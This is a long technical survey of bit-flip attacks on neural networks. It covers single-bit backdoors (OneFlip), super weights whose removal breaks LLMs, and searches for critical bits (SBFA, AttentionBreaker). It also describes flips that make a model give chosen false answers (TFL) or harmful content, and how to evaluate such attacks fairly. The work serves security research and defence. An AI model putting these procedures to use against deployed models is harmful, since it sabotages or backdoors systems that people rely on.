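Gradient descent adjusts both so that the chosen feature dominates all the others, and a penalty keeps the mask faint. The weights stay fixed during this stage. Earlier backdoor attacks usually worked in the opposite order, choosing a trigger first and then searching for bits to match it.

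| Task and model | Accuracy before | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Attack success rate | Success with trigger alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.45% | 0.01 | 99.96% | 14.26% |
| Traffic signs, VGG-16 | 90.85% | 0.16 | 99.35% | 4.57% |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct-ResNet-18 | 74.96% | 0.05 | 99.93% | 1.36% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B-16 | 81.07% | 0.003 | 99.33% | 0.65% |

CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and ViT-B-16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The attack success rate averaged 99.6% over the four models, and accuracy fell by an average of 0.06 points. Four other pairings of model and dataset gave similar results.

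The success rates are uniform partly because the attacker keeps only combinations of weight and trigger that worked on all 1,024 sample images. This selection is fair because a real attacker could do it too. The last column is more informative because it shows that the trigger achieves little without the flip, whereas in the ROBBIN experiments the trigger patch alone often fooled the classifier. A stricter comparison uses the best fixed pattern an attacker could add to images without changing the weights. One method for finding such a pattern, using the same 1,024 images, succeeded on 29% to 56% of test images, so the flip still contributes a great deal.

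OneFlip requires a full-precision (FP32) model because its selection rule relies on exponent bits, which INT8 weights don't have. In INT8, no flip can make a weight much larger than the largest one already in the layer, so the altered weight may not stand out enough from the others. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents SOLEFLIP, a different attack that needs only one flip to backdoor a quantised model, whose weights are stored as small integers such as INT8.

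Li and colleagues also flipped the bit on two real machines, one with DDR3 memory and one with DDR4, where they found 22,918 weak cells. About half of these flipped from 0 to 1, the direction OneFlip needs. The attack still depends on flipping one bit and no others. When Roy and colleagues later tested it on memory with many weak cells, unintended flips cut both its success rate and the model's accuracy.

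### OneFlip and defences

The paper describes OneFlip as resilient to backdoor defences, but the researchers tested only one, retraining. They trained each model for five more passes through its training data, which changed the weights and left the attacker with an out-of-date copy. They then let the attacker adapt by also flipping the six other lower exponent bits of the chosen weight, one at a time.

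| Model's task | Average success after retraining | Best case after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13.3% | 99.9% |
| Traffic signs | 5.2% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.4% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 2.2% | 98.9% |

Li and colleagues emphasise the best case, in which some combination of bit and trigger still works almost perfectly after retraining. The triggers still drove their features, so the attacker needs only a weight that is still suitable. But the averages are close to what the trigger achieved alone before retraining, so a typical combination gained almost nothing from the flip. An attacker without the new weights doesn't know which combination works, and each guess requires another precise flip in the victim's memory. Retraining therefore looks like a more useful defence than the paper's summary suggests, though an attacker who obtains the new weights can start again.

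For the other defences, the paper gives arguments but no experiments. Inspecting a model for backdoors before deployment can't catch a later flip. Repeating the inspection while the model runs leaves gaps between checks, and frequent checks use computing time. Filtering out suspicious inputs is a more serious obstacle, since the attacker has to submit an image containing the trigger. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say OneFlip could use stealthier triggers from other work, but they did not test whether those would still activate the feature strongly enough. They consider the practical risk low because the attacker must obtain the model's weights and run a program on the same physical machine as the model.

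## Changing one parameter of a language model

Language models usually have billions of weights, hundreds of times as many as a typical image classifier, and most of these weights matter very little. But many language models depend so heavily on a few weights that changing one of them ruins the output. An attacker who has the model can find such a weight in minutes. Making a model give one particular false answer usually takes more changes.

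### Super weights

A model can be expected to withstand the loss of one weight if each weight contributes only a little to the output. Suppose a unit adds up 10,000 products, each a weight of about 0.01 times an activation of about 1, with mixed signs. The products mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 1, and removing any one weight shifts that total by only 0.01. But if one of the weights is 2 and multiplies an activation of 300, that product contributes 600 while the other 9,999 together still contribute about 1, so removing that weight removes almost the entire output.

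Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found weights like this in several public models. They tested Llama-7B by setting chosen weights to zero. (They are a different team from the Yu and colleagues who studied attacks on robustness.)

| Weights set to zero | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
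| 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| One super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| One super weight, with the activation it creates restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Some of the 7,000 other weights were larger than the super weight, so size alone doesn't explain its importance. The super weight matters because it multiplies an unusually large activation, producing an enormous one. A feed-forward layer expands a token's activations into a longer list, then uses a second matrix to bring the list back to its original length. Super weights are in this second matrix, usually in an early layer. Skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output, carry the enormous activation through the rest of the model. Its size and position are the same whatever the prompt.

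Later layers developed with this constant always present, and they depend on it. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, connect such activations to "attention sinks", a pattern in which a model directs much of its attention to the first token regardless of its meaning. Losing the activation can't explain all of the damage, because restoring it in Llama-7B recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy. Yu and colleagues also found that removing the super weight makes common words and punctuation more likely. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

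Setting a weight to zero is a single-parameter attack. Flipping the second-highest exponent bit of a typical BF16 weight has almost the same effect, and a range check would normally miss it.

Each model that Yu and colleagues examined had between one and six super weights. Training a model to follow instructions left the super weights in the same positions, so an attacker could locate them in the public base model.

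Oh and colleagues studied the two matrices that produce the large activation entering the second stage. Their "massive weights" are whole rows of these matrices, so the top five in Llama-3-8B amount to 40,960 numbers, or about 0.0005% of the model. Setting those rows to zero cut average accuracy on five tests from 73.0% to 39.4%. In Llama-3.1-405B, a model about fifty times larger, the same attack cut it from 81.3% to 38.1%. When they instead kept only the top five rows and set the rest of both matrices to zero, accuracy was 71.0% in the smaller model and 76.4% in the larger one. These single-layer attacks show that a very large model can still depend on a tiny part of one layer, but they don't show that changing one parameter is enough to cause such a drop.

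### How general the effect is

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeated the removal test on ten models. Five of the tests used super weights identified in earlier work, and all five models collapsed. Phi-3-mini's perplexity, for example, rose from 9.48 to 3,543. Only the test on Mistral-7B removed a single weight, while the others removed between two and six at once.

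In the other five models, removing the two largest weights from the relevant matrices had no measurable effect. The researchers conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal. That may be true, but this test is weak evidence for it because the super weight in Llama-7B wasn't the largest weight. One of the five unaffected models was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which *SBFA* had already found dozens of bits that could each ruin the model.

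A second test measured sensitivity to very small changes. The researchers changed each of the five leading super-weight candidates in every layer of a small Qwen model by 0.0001 and compared the effect on the loss with that of changing a random weight by the same amount. The candidates had 3.39 times the effect on average and 72 times at most, but the median was only 1.09, so in half of the comparisons the candidate had about the same effect as a random weight or less. A few extreme cases raised the mean. The paper's summary that these positions are 3 to 72 times more sensitive is therefore misleading.

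The median is strong evidence against the idea that each layer has several unusually sensitive weights. It is weaker evidence about true super weights, because most of the 120 candidates (five in each of 24 layers) were probably ordinary weights. Yu and colleagues never found more than six super weights in a model.

Such candidates can still matter as a group. When Subramanian and colleagues trained 4,096 of them in OLMo-1B and froze everything else, accuracy on school science questions fell from 60.7% to 26.3%, close to guessing. Training 4,096 random weights in the same kind of layer instead raised accuracy to 64.2%, although they ran that comparison only once.

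Some models may have no super weights. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its many feed-forward networks, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that very few of these experts are crucial. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, looked for individual super weights in four such models. Removing the candidates stopped only Qwen3-MoE from writing coherent text. This was a small experiment published on a company's website, and the search method may have missed the important weights in the other three models.

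### Searching for the most damaging bit

Super weights are a by-product of research on how models work and how to compress them. *SBFA* instead searches directly for a bit whose flip would ruin the model, while obeying the in-range rule. It gives each weight $w$ a score:

$$\text{score} = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right| \times \max_b |\Delta w_b|$$

A weight's score is the size of its loss gradient multiplied by the largest in-range change that flipping any one bit $b$ of the weight can make. A weight with a gradient of 4 that a flip can change by at most 0.1 scores 0.4. A weight with a gradient of 0.5 that a flip can change by up to 1.2 scores 0.6, so it ranks higher.

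Scoring every weight would take too long, so the search keeps a list of the 100 best candidates and skips weights that can't get onto it. Suppose the lowest score on the list is 0.5, and the next layer's weights run from −0.3 to 0.3. A flip that keeps a weight in that range can change it by at most 0.6. If the layer's largest gradient is 0.8, no weight in it can score above 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the search skips the whole layer. When it can't skip a layer, it works through the weights from the largest gradient down and stops at the first one that can't reach the list. In Qwen3-14B, it scored 15,569 of the 14.8 billion weights.

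The attacker then flips each of the 100 candidates in turn, measures the model's accuracy, and picks the most damaging one. This step is needed partly because the score does not indicate whether a flip would raise or lower the loss. The whole search took about 18 minutes for Qwen3-14B on one GPU.

The experiments covered seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, stored in BF16 or INT8. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and SST-2, which involves classifying sentences as positive or negative. A bit counted as critical if flipping it alone pushed accuracy below chance, which is 25% on MMLU and 50% on SST-2.

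| Model | MMLU accuracy before attack, BF16 | Critical bits in BF16 (MMLU / SST-2) | Critical bits in INT8 weights (MMLU / SST-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53% | 53 / 62 | 2 / 31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69% | 15 / 15 | 2 / none |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 8 / 8 | 2 / 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70% | 38 / 30 | 2 / 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68% | 52 / 59 | 2 / 9 |
| Gemma3-12B | 72% | 22 / 7 | none / none |
| Qwen3-14B | 77% | 40 / 37 | 2 / 2 |

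In BF16, the best single flip reduced every model's accuracy to zero on both tests. Guessing would still get half of the SST-2 questions right. Scoring required an exact match with the reference answer, so a score of zero probably means that the model stopped producing usable answers, not that it began giving the opposite ones.

INT8 gave some protection when the attacker could flip bits only in the integer weights. The attack on Gemma3-12B then took five flips to reduce MMLU accuracy to 4% and seven to reduce SST-2 accuracy to 43%. On Qwen3-4B, it took three flips for SST-2. But when the attacker could also flip bits in the few numbers that INT8 models keep in 16-bit formats, one flip was enough for every model on both tests. An owner therefore can't rely on INT8 to stop a single-bit attack unless something else protects the 16-bit numbers.

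The results are the best of three runs, and each accuracy figure comes from 100 examples. Neither choice casts much doubt on the collapses, because an attacker could also run the search three times, and a model guessing on MMLU would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting all 100 questions wrong. The counts of critical bits are much less precise. A model whose true accuracy is 28% would score below 25% on 100 questions about one time in five, so some bits near the threshold could have landed on either side by chance. The search also tests only 100 candidates at a time, so a count of 40 does not estimate the number of critical bits in the whole model.

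Flipping the bits chosen for their effect on MMLU also damaged performance on other tasks. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B fell to zero on SST-2 and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but remained at 32% and 41% on easy science questions. In *TFL*, a later comparison by the same research group, the INT8 version of Qwen3-8B still answered 29% of trivia questions after one flip, but scored 1% or less on reading comprehension and mathematics.

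In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, many critical bits were in a single early feed-forward matrix, the type of matrix that contains super weights. When the researchers excluded that matrix from the search, they still found 18 critical bits, mostly in another early matrix, so protecting one matrix would not have stopped the attack. In Gemma3-12B, the critical bits clustered in later layers.

### Searching for combinations and for changes in output

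Earlier searches for vulnerable bits made language models look more robust than they are. *SBFA* cites a search that flipped 500 sign bits in Qwen-1.8B and left its SST-2 accuracy at 94%. Because it chose bits differently, *SBFA* cut the same model's accuracy to zero by flipping only one.

*AttentionBreaker* (Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) searches for a small set of bits that are especially damaging when flipped together. Progressive bit search recalculates the gradients after every flip, which takes too much time and memory in a large model. To avoid this, *AttentionBreaker* first narrows the search to the model's most sensitive weights and then runs an evolutionary search. An evolutionary search starts with many candidate sets, keeps the most damaging, and combines and randomly alters them to produce the next generation.

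In an eight-bit version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the search found three bit flips that together cut MMLU accuracy from 67.3% to zero. *SBFA* reports the same result with one flip, but it also allowed flips in the 16-bit numbers, so the two attackers may have been choosing from different sets of bits. An evolutionary search can find bits that are harmless alone but destructive together, which a ranking of individual bits would miss. But finding three flips that work doesn't show that the attack needs all three.

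Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, studied GGUF files, a common format for running compressed models on ordinary computers. They rank a bit by how much flipping it changes the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens, averaged over prompts. If $P$ is the original set of probabilities and $P'$ the altered one, the change for one prompt is

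$$D(P' \,\|\, P) = \sum_y P'(y)\,\log\frac{P'(y)}{P(y)}$$

Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 80% and another 20%. A flip that changes these to 75% and 25% scores about 0.007, and a flip that reverses them scores about 0.83. The score measures the model's actual output after the flip, so it can reveal large effects that a gradient does not show. However, the model has to run again for every bit tested. The researchers therefore estimate the score from sampled prompts and then use gradients to narrow the list of bits.

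The most sensitive bits fell into three groups of five, according to whether flipping them led to factual errors, weaker reasoning or harmful content. For the third group, 91.2% of sampled responses were harmful. One reply to an ordinary question called for the extermination of humans.

The experiment is weak evidence that a single bit flip can give a model a chosen malicious character. Accuracy in the harmful-content group fell to 5.2%, compared with 57.3% after random flips, so the models in that group were mostly broken. The description of the experiment also mentions units of 500 bit flips, so it is unclear how many of the averages describe single flips.

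Yan and colleagues also report that larger models were more robust. After 5,000 bit flips, accuracy was 4.8% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 58.4% in one with 70 billion. *SBFA* tested a smaller range of sizes and found no such advantage: one flip was enough in both its smallest and its largest model. Redundancy may help a model absorb thousands of flips that each do a little harm, but it doesn't help much when the attacker can pick one bit on which the rest of the model depends.

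### Breaking a model and steering it

An attacker who only wants to break a model can accept almost any wrong output. The broken model might repeat one word, produce random symbols or, as Wang and colleagues observed after some single flips, tend to give the same string to different prompts. An early weight that affects every token is ideal for breaking a model but a poor choice for changing one answer, because altering it changes all the other answers too.

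Some attacks have narrower aims but don't choose the model's words. *BitHydra* (2025) makes models keep generating text. With one to four bit flips, more than 90% of prompts produced output up to the length limit. *SilentStriker* (2025) tries to make answers wrong but still fluent, since gibberish quickly reveals an attack. In *TFL*'s comparison, its 50 flips cut accuracy to 13% or less on every task. The 50 flips were a fixed allowance, so fewer might have been enough.

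*TFL* itself goes further by choosing the false answer. It uses two questions, one about the first president of the United States and one about the highest mountain in the world. Its loss counts only the tokens that the attacker wants to see:

$$L_T = -\frac{1}{N_T}\sum_i \log p(y_i)$$

Here $p(y_i)$ is the probability of the $i$-th desired token and $N_T$ is the number of desired tokens. If there is one desired token, raising its probability from 1% to 50% lowers the loss from 4.6 to 0.7.

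The attack uses the same score as *SBFA* to find 100 candidate bits, then re-ranks them by weighing progress towards the false answer against damage on unrelated material. For example, a flip that cuts the target loss by 40% and accuracy elsewhere by 5% (a net benefit of 35 points) would rank above one that cuts the loss by 50% and accuracy by 30% (a net benefit of 20). The attack makes the best flip and repeats the process on the altered model.

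For both plausible false answers together, the attack needed 3 or 4 flips in Qwen3-8B, 7 in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and 13 or 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The choice of false answer made a large difference, as these results for Qwen3-8B in BF16 show.

| Chosen false answer | Flips | Reading score afterwards | Mathematics accuracy afterwards | Trivia accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
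| President: William Henry Harrison | 1 | 75% | 84% | 49% |
| President: Sakiko | 8 | 69% | 68% | 33% |
| Mountain: Mount Chimborazo | 3 | 78% | 83% | 62% |
| Mountain: Mount Anon | 14 | 59% | 61% | 36% |
| Harrison and Chimborazo | 4 | 76% | 81% | 48% |
| Sakiko and Anon | 32 | 52% | 60% | 32% |

Flipping one bit can sometimes make a model give a chosen false answer, at least when that answer is already among the likelier alternatives. Harrison was a president, though not the first, while "Sakiko" is a Japanese given name unrelated to the question. Making the model give implausible answers took more bit flips and left it worse at everything else.

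The last layer, which has a row of weights for each token, shows why the number of flips grows. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was about to answer "George", that token scored 26.4 and "John" scored 17.4, so an attacker who wants "John Adams" has to close a gap of 9. Suppose the largest feature entering the layer is 10 and the layer's weights span a range of 0.5. One in-range flip can then change a score by at most 10 × 0.5 = 5, so the attacker needs at least two. Each flip also changes the score of "John" or "George" in other sentences where the same feature is active.

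The main experiments altered only this last layer. When the attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could alter any layer, it needed 4 flips instead of 13, but mathematics accuracy fell to zero, compared with 65% after the last-layer attack. The 4-flip attack produced the chosen answers by wrecking much of the model, so a low flip count alone doesn't show that an attacker has precise control.

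## How the attacks are tested and what the scores mean

Flip counts and accuracy losses from different studies are hard to compare because researchers use different thresholds, questions and ways of choosing what to attack. In a sound test, the only difference between the attacked and unattacked models is the change being studied.

### Setting up a fair test

A fair test of a single-bit or single-layer attack goes roughly like this:

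1. The researchers fix the threat model in advance, including which numbers the attacker may change and what counts as success.
2. They use one set of data to choose the layers, weights or bits to attack.
3. They attack one candidate, measure the model on a second set of data, and restore the original weights before trying the next.
4. They repeat the trials with random changes under the same budget.
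5. They report the results of all the trials as well as the worst one.

The second set of data matters because the worst candidate's score may be partly bad luck. Suppose 100 different flips each leave a language model with a true accuracy of 30% on four-option questions, but each flip changes different answers. On a test of 100 questions, the lowest of the 100 scores will typically be about 19%. A researcher who reports that score will conclude that the flip pushed the model below the 25% expected from guessing, but the model would score about 30% on new questions. *SBFA* appears to use the same 100 questions to choose the most damaging bit and to report the damage. This hardly matters for flips that cut accuracy to zero, but it makes results near the threshold unreliable.

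Comparing an attack with random changes shows how much of the damage comes from the attacker's choice of bits. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, attacked INT8 models that control robots. A few chosen bit flips cut the robots' success rate to zero, while hundreds of random flips did no harm. Choosing the bits helped much less in *Bit-Flip Fault Attack* (2025), a study of graph neural networks, which process data about linked items. Overall, the chosen flips did only slightly more damage than random flips at the same error rate, although in the attack's best case they cut accuracy to 51%, compared with 74% for random flips.

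The random changes also have to be of the same kind as the attack's. When Abumandour and colleagues spread up to 64 random flips over all of a model's stored bits, median accuracy barely changed on most of their ten models. Random flips among the few numbers stored in wider formats ruined the same models. A selector that targeted those numbers would seem much better than random flips spread over all the bits, but no better than random flips among those numbers.

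An average score can hide rare but severe failures. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) caused random single-bit faults in three language models with FP16 weights. They made the models always choose the highest-scoring token, so any difference in output came from the fault. Faults in stored weights did the most harm on a programming test, where average accuracy fell from 42.4% to 37.4%. That drop could mean that every fault did slight damage, or that about one in twenty turned a right answer into a wrong one and the rest did nothing.

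The full set of results can distinguish these cases. *Rotated Robustness* ran 1,000 trials on each of four models, flipping about three bits in ten thousand each time. Perplexity passed 100 in 34 trials on Qwen2.5-7B but in only one on Llama-2-7B. In the worst Qwen trial, it reached 32,500. A researcher who ran 20 trials on the Qwen model would have had an even chance of seeing no failure. Even 1,000 trials without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

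Each of those trials involved hundreds of thousands or millions of flips, so the researchers could not tell from a collapse which flip had caused it. In an earlier test on OPT-125M, they narrowed down the flips from some failed trials, replayed them one at a time, and found single bits that could reproduce a collapse on their own.

### What the scores measure

Suppose a language model answers 640 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. After an attacker flips one bit, it answers 320 correctly. It now misses 340 of the original 640 but happens to get 20 of the other 360 right. A second chosen flip lowers accuracy to 27%, and a third to 24%. The attacker also tests 64 bits one at a time. Five of them cut accuracy by at least half, but none brings it below 25%.

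| Score | How to compute it | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Share of ordinary inputs that the attacked model gets right | 32% after the first flip |
| Relative accuracy drop | Accuracy lost, divided by the original accuracy | (64 − 32) / 64 = 0.5 |
| Attack success rate | Share of test inputs on which the attacker achieves the aim | 340 / 640 = 53%, if the aim is to make right answers wrong |
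| Flips to collapse | Number of flips before accuracy falls below a threshold | 3, if the threshold is 25% |
| Number of critical bits | Number of bits that each cross a threshold when flipped alone | 5 if the threshold is half the original accuracy, 0 if it is 25% |

Perplexity needs no questions, only a sample of real text. If the model gives the $n$ tokens of the text probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, then

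$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n}\right)^{1/n}$$

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to the three tokens in a text, its perplexity is 4. If a flip lowers those probabilities to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the perplexity rises to 10, as though the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

Definitions vary between papers. Duan and colleagues use "clean accuracy" to mean the accuracy of the unattacked model. They calculate the attack success rate only on inputs that the model got right before the attack, so that its existing mistakes don't count as successes. For attacks on one chosen image, *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) measures accuracy without that image or the images used to construct the attack.

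A backdoor's attack success rate means little without the model's clean accuracy. *FlipVLA* (2026) planted a backdoor in a robot-control model to make the robot fail when a trigger was present. The robot completed about 10% of its tasks with the trigger and 98% without it. Random bit flips made it fail every task, with or without the trigger. If only failures with the trigger counted, the random flips would look like the better backdoor, but *FlipVLA* gives them a success rate of zero.

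The number of flips needed to cause collapse depends heavily on the threshold. In *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2022) trained five copies of the image classifier VGG-11, each from a different random start. They attacked each copy five times with progressive bit search, using a different sample of images each time. The table shows the average number of flips for the most fragile and the most robust copy at each threshold.

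| Accuracy to reach | Flips for the most fragile copy | Flips for the most robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| 25% | 13.2 | 19.6 |
| 11% | 42.6 | 113.2 |

The first few flips caused most of the drop in accuracy, and the number needed for this was similar for every copy. Most of the remaining flips lowered accuracy from 25% to 11%, when the classifier was already useless. For the most robust copy, the number of flips needed to reach 11% had a standard deviation of 52 between attacks. So if researchers tested only one protected copy and one unprotected copy, a defence that appeared to double the number of flips to collapse might have had no effect. Hector and colleagues recommend fixing the number of flips in advance or reporting results at several accuracy thresholds.

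### One flip at a time in twelve models

Wang and colleagues followed most of this procedure in their study of single-bit flips. They tested three language models and nine vision-language models, which are built on those language models and answer questions about images. Five selectors each chose 64 bits in every language model. Two, DNL and 1-DNL, came from Galil and colleagues and needed no real text. The other three (GDF, AttentionBreaker and progressive bit search) used 16 passages from Wikipedia.

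The researchers measured the damage on 128 other passages, 1,140 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 300 questions about images. For each trial, they restored the original weights, converted the attacked matrix to INT8, flipped one bit and converted the matrix back to BF16. The baseline went through the same conversions without the flip. The table shows how many of each selector's 64 bits cut accuracy by at least half when flipped alone. Ranges cover the three vision-language models built on each language model.

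| Selector | Llama-2-7B | Models built on it | Gemma-2-2B | Models built on it | Mistral-7B | Models built on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1-DNL | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 9–12 |
| GDF | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AttentionBreaker | 1 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 62–63 |
| Progressive bit search | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5–6 | 44 | 33–46 |

On Mistral-7B, AttentionBreaker found 62 such bits, while DNL and GDF found one each. A researcher using only DNL would have concluded that single flips rarely hurt this model. AttentionBreaker found no harmful bits in Gemma-2-2B, so no selector was best on every model. The study did not test random flips for comparison, so it can't show how much better than chance the weaker selectors were.

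The accuracy figures for Llama-2-7B understate the damage, probably because of the threshold. Only one of AttentionBreaker's 64 bits halved the model's accuracy, but 61 raised its perplexity from 8.4 to more than 1,000. The undamaged model answered 47.1% of the MMLU questions correctly, so falling to the 25% expected from guessing would be a relative drop of 0.47. Mistral-7B started at 64.1%, so falling to 25% would be a drop of 0.61. A cut-off of 0.5 therefore counts Mistral-7B as badly damaged if it is reduced to guessing, but not Llama-2-7B.

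The scoring method also hides some of the damage. For 60 of the 64 AttentionBreaker bits, at least 90% of the damaged Llama model's top-ranked outputs were something other than A, B, C or D. If only an exact answer counted, its accuracy could not exceed 10%. Nearly all the recorded accuracies were above 23%, so the scoring must have compared only the four options and ignored any other output the model ranked higher. *SBFA* requires an exact match, so a model that it scores near zero could score about 25% if only the four options were compared.

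### The same positions in models built on them

Wang and colleagues tested the same positions in the vision-language models without running a new search. For Mistral-7B, almost all the harmful positions AttentionBreaker had found stayed harmful.

For Llama-2-7B, the number rose from one to 64 largely because the image questions were open-ended, so a broken model couldn't score 25% by guessing. Perplexity allows a fairer comparison. It rose above 1,000 for 61 bits in the language model and 63 in each of the vision-language models built on it, so the damage carried over largely unchanged.

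Before any attack, the three models built on Gemma-2-2B had perplexities between 97 and 178, so a threshold of 100 would already classify two of them as broken.

### When one output dominates

Accuracy doesn't show whether a model is making varied mistakes or repeating the same answer. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured output dominance, the share of inputs on which a model gives its most common output. A model that answers "A" to 600 of 1,000 questions has a dominance of 0.6.

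Progressive bit search found 18 bits in Llama-2-7B that raised dominance above 0.5, usually because the model kept answering "A". For at least 14 of them, accuracy fell by less than a tenth. This is possible because the undamaged model got more than half of the questions wrong, and replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. But on Mistral-7B, at least 31 of the 64 bits chosen by the same method halved accuracy without making any one output dominant.

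The published baselines don't include dominance, which makes the Llama result harder to interpret. None of the 64 DNL flips, which did almost no damage, raised dominance above 0.5, so the undamaged model was probably below that level too. But if that model already chose "A" 45% of the time, some of the flips had only a small effect.

### Searches that fail

Failing to find a harmful bit doesn't prove that there are none. Four of the five selectors found no bit in Gemma-2-2B that cut accuracy by at least a tenth, but progressive bit search found five such bits. Similarly, a language model withstood 500 flips chosen by one method, but a later method ruined it with a single flip.

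Testing each layer separately can expose this kind of failure. Hector and colleagues attacked a digit classifier that had one convolutional layer followed by four ordinary ones. When progressive bit search could choose from the whole network, it flipped bits almost entirely in the last layer. When it was restricted to the first layer, it needed over 50 fewer flips to reduce accuracy to 20%. The search picks the single flip that looks best at each step, so it missed a series of early-layer flips that worked better together. In a similar network without the convolutional layer, restricting the attack to the first layer made it much weaker, so a sound test runs the attack both with and without the restriction.

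Only an exhaustive test or a mathematical proof, like those Zhang and colleagues produced for small networks, can show that no harmful flip exists, and the result applies only to the inputs and changes it covers.

### Losses that the attack didn't cause

An attacked INT8 model's score should be compared with the score of the same INT8 model before the attack, on the same questions. In *SBFA*, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71% on MMLU in BF16 and 63% in one INT8 test before any attack. With the BF16 score as the baseline, the unattacked INT8 model would already show a relative drop of 11%, enough to meet the 10% criterion that Hong and colleagues used for a vulnerable parameter. In another test, the INT8 version scored 73%, probably because that test drew a different set of 100 questions.

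A low baseline score can hide damage. On a two-option reasoning test in several languages, the models Huang and colleagues studied averaged 55.7% before any fault. Guessing would give about 50%, so even a completely broken model would lose less than six points.

Numerical errors should be counted separately from wrong answers. A flip can produce infinite or undefined values, which may stop the program. If the evaluation counts the missing answers as wrong, a crashed model looks the same as one that confidently gives false answers. The difference matters because an owner will notice a crash and may reload the weights. Flip counts can also conflate crashes with lost accuracy. *SBFA* counts flips until accuracy reaches its lowest point or a numerical error stops the program, so the older attack that crashed Qwen-1.8B has a count of four even though accuracy was still 73%.

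### Best runs and typical runs

Researchers often report the best of several runs. *SBFA* reports the best of three, and Galil and colleagues mark some results in their comparison of attacks as the best of five. If an attack works in 30% of runs, the best of three will succeed 66% of the time and the best of five 83% of the time.

Reporting the best result is reasonable when the attacker can test the attack repeatedly on a private copy of the model and use only the most successful version. It overstates the danger from an attacker who gets one attempt or doesn't have the exact weights. Duan and colleagues instead report the average of five runs, which better represents typical damage but can hide the worst case.

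Figures from separate papers are a poor basis for comparison even when each is accurate. When Duan and colleagues ran the published code for Aegis, a defence against bit flips, it lowered an image classifier's ordinary accuracy by 17.2 points, whereas the original Aegis paper reported a loss of 1.26 points.

### Simulated flips and real memory

Most of these tests change the stored numbers in software, so they measure what a flip would do if an attacker could make it. Wang and colleagues explicitly leave open whether an attacker could make their flips in hardware.

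The chance that an attacker can flip one particular bit of a model depends on how many of the memory's bits are weak. Abumandour and colleagues calculated this chance for an attacker who has mapped one gigabyte of memory. If one bit in a hundred million is weak, the chance is about 0.26%. On the server they tested, about 37 bits in a million were weak, which raises the chance above 99% if the attacker can freely choose where in memory to place the model's data. A selector's most damaging bit may therefore be impossible to flip on one machine and easy to flip on another.

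## What differs between architectures

Researchers often describe one architecture as more fragile than another, but most of these comparisons don't isolate the effect of any one design feature. Published models usually differ in many ways at once, including their layers, training data, number format and size. An experiment isolates a feature only if it changes that feature and keeps everything else the same, as Hong and colleagues did when they swapped the activation function in a digit classifier.

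### Early filters

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across an image. In the first layers, many kernels respond to simple features such as edges, and every later layer depends on their output. Deep Neural Lesion (DNL), an attack that Galil and colleagues first posted in 2025, exploits this dependence. The attacker flips the sign bits of the weights with the largest absolute values in the first ten layers, without using any images or running the model.

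Flipping the sign of a weight $w$ changes it by $-2w$. At the end of training the gradient of the loss is close to zero, so the main effect comes from the curvature $H$ of the loss:

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}H(2w)^2 = 2Hw^2$$

If the weights in a layer have similar curvature, flipping the largest does the most damage. This is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes a small change and flipping a large weight makes a large one. A one-pass version of the attack also runs one random input through the model and uses the gradients to refine the ranking.

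In convolutional models, the attacker flips at most one weight per kernel, because a second flip can undo the effect of the first. For example, a kernel with weights 1 and −1 compares neighbouring pixels. Flipping the sign of one weight makes the kernel add the pixels instead, but flipping both makes it compare them again.

| Kernel | Output on an even patch (0.8, 0.8) | Output on an edge (0.8, 0.2) |
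|---|---|---|
| Original (1, −1) | 0 | 0.6 |
| One flip (1, 1) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Two flips (−1, 1) | 0 | −0.6 |

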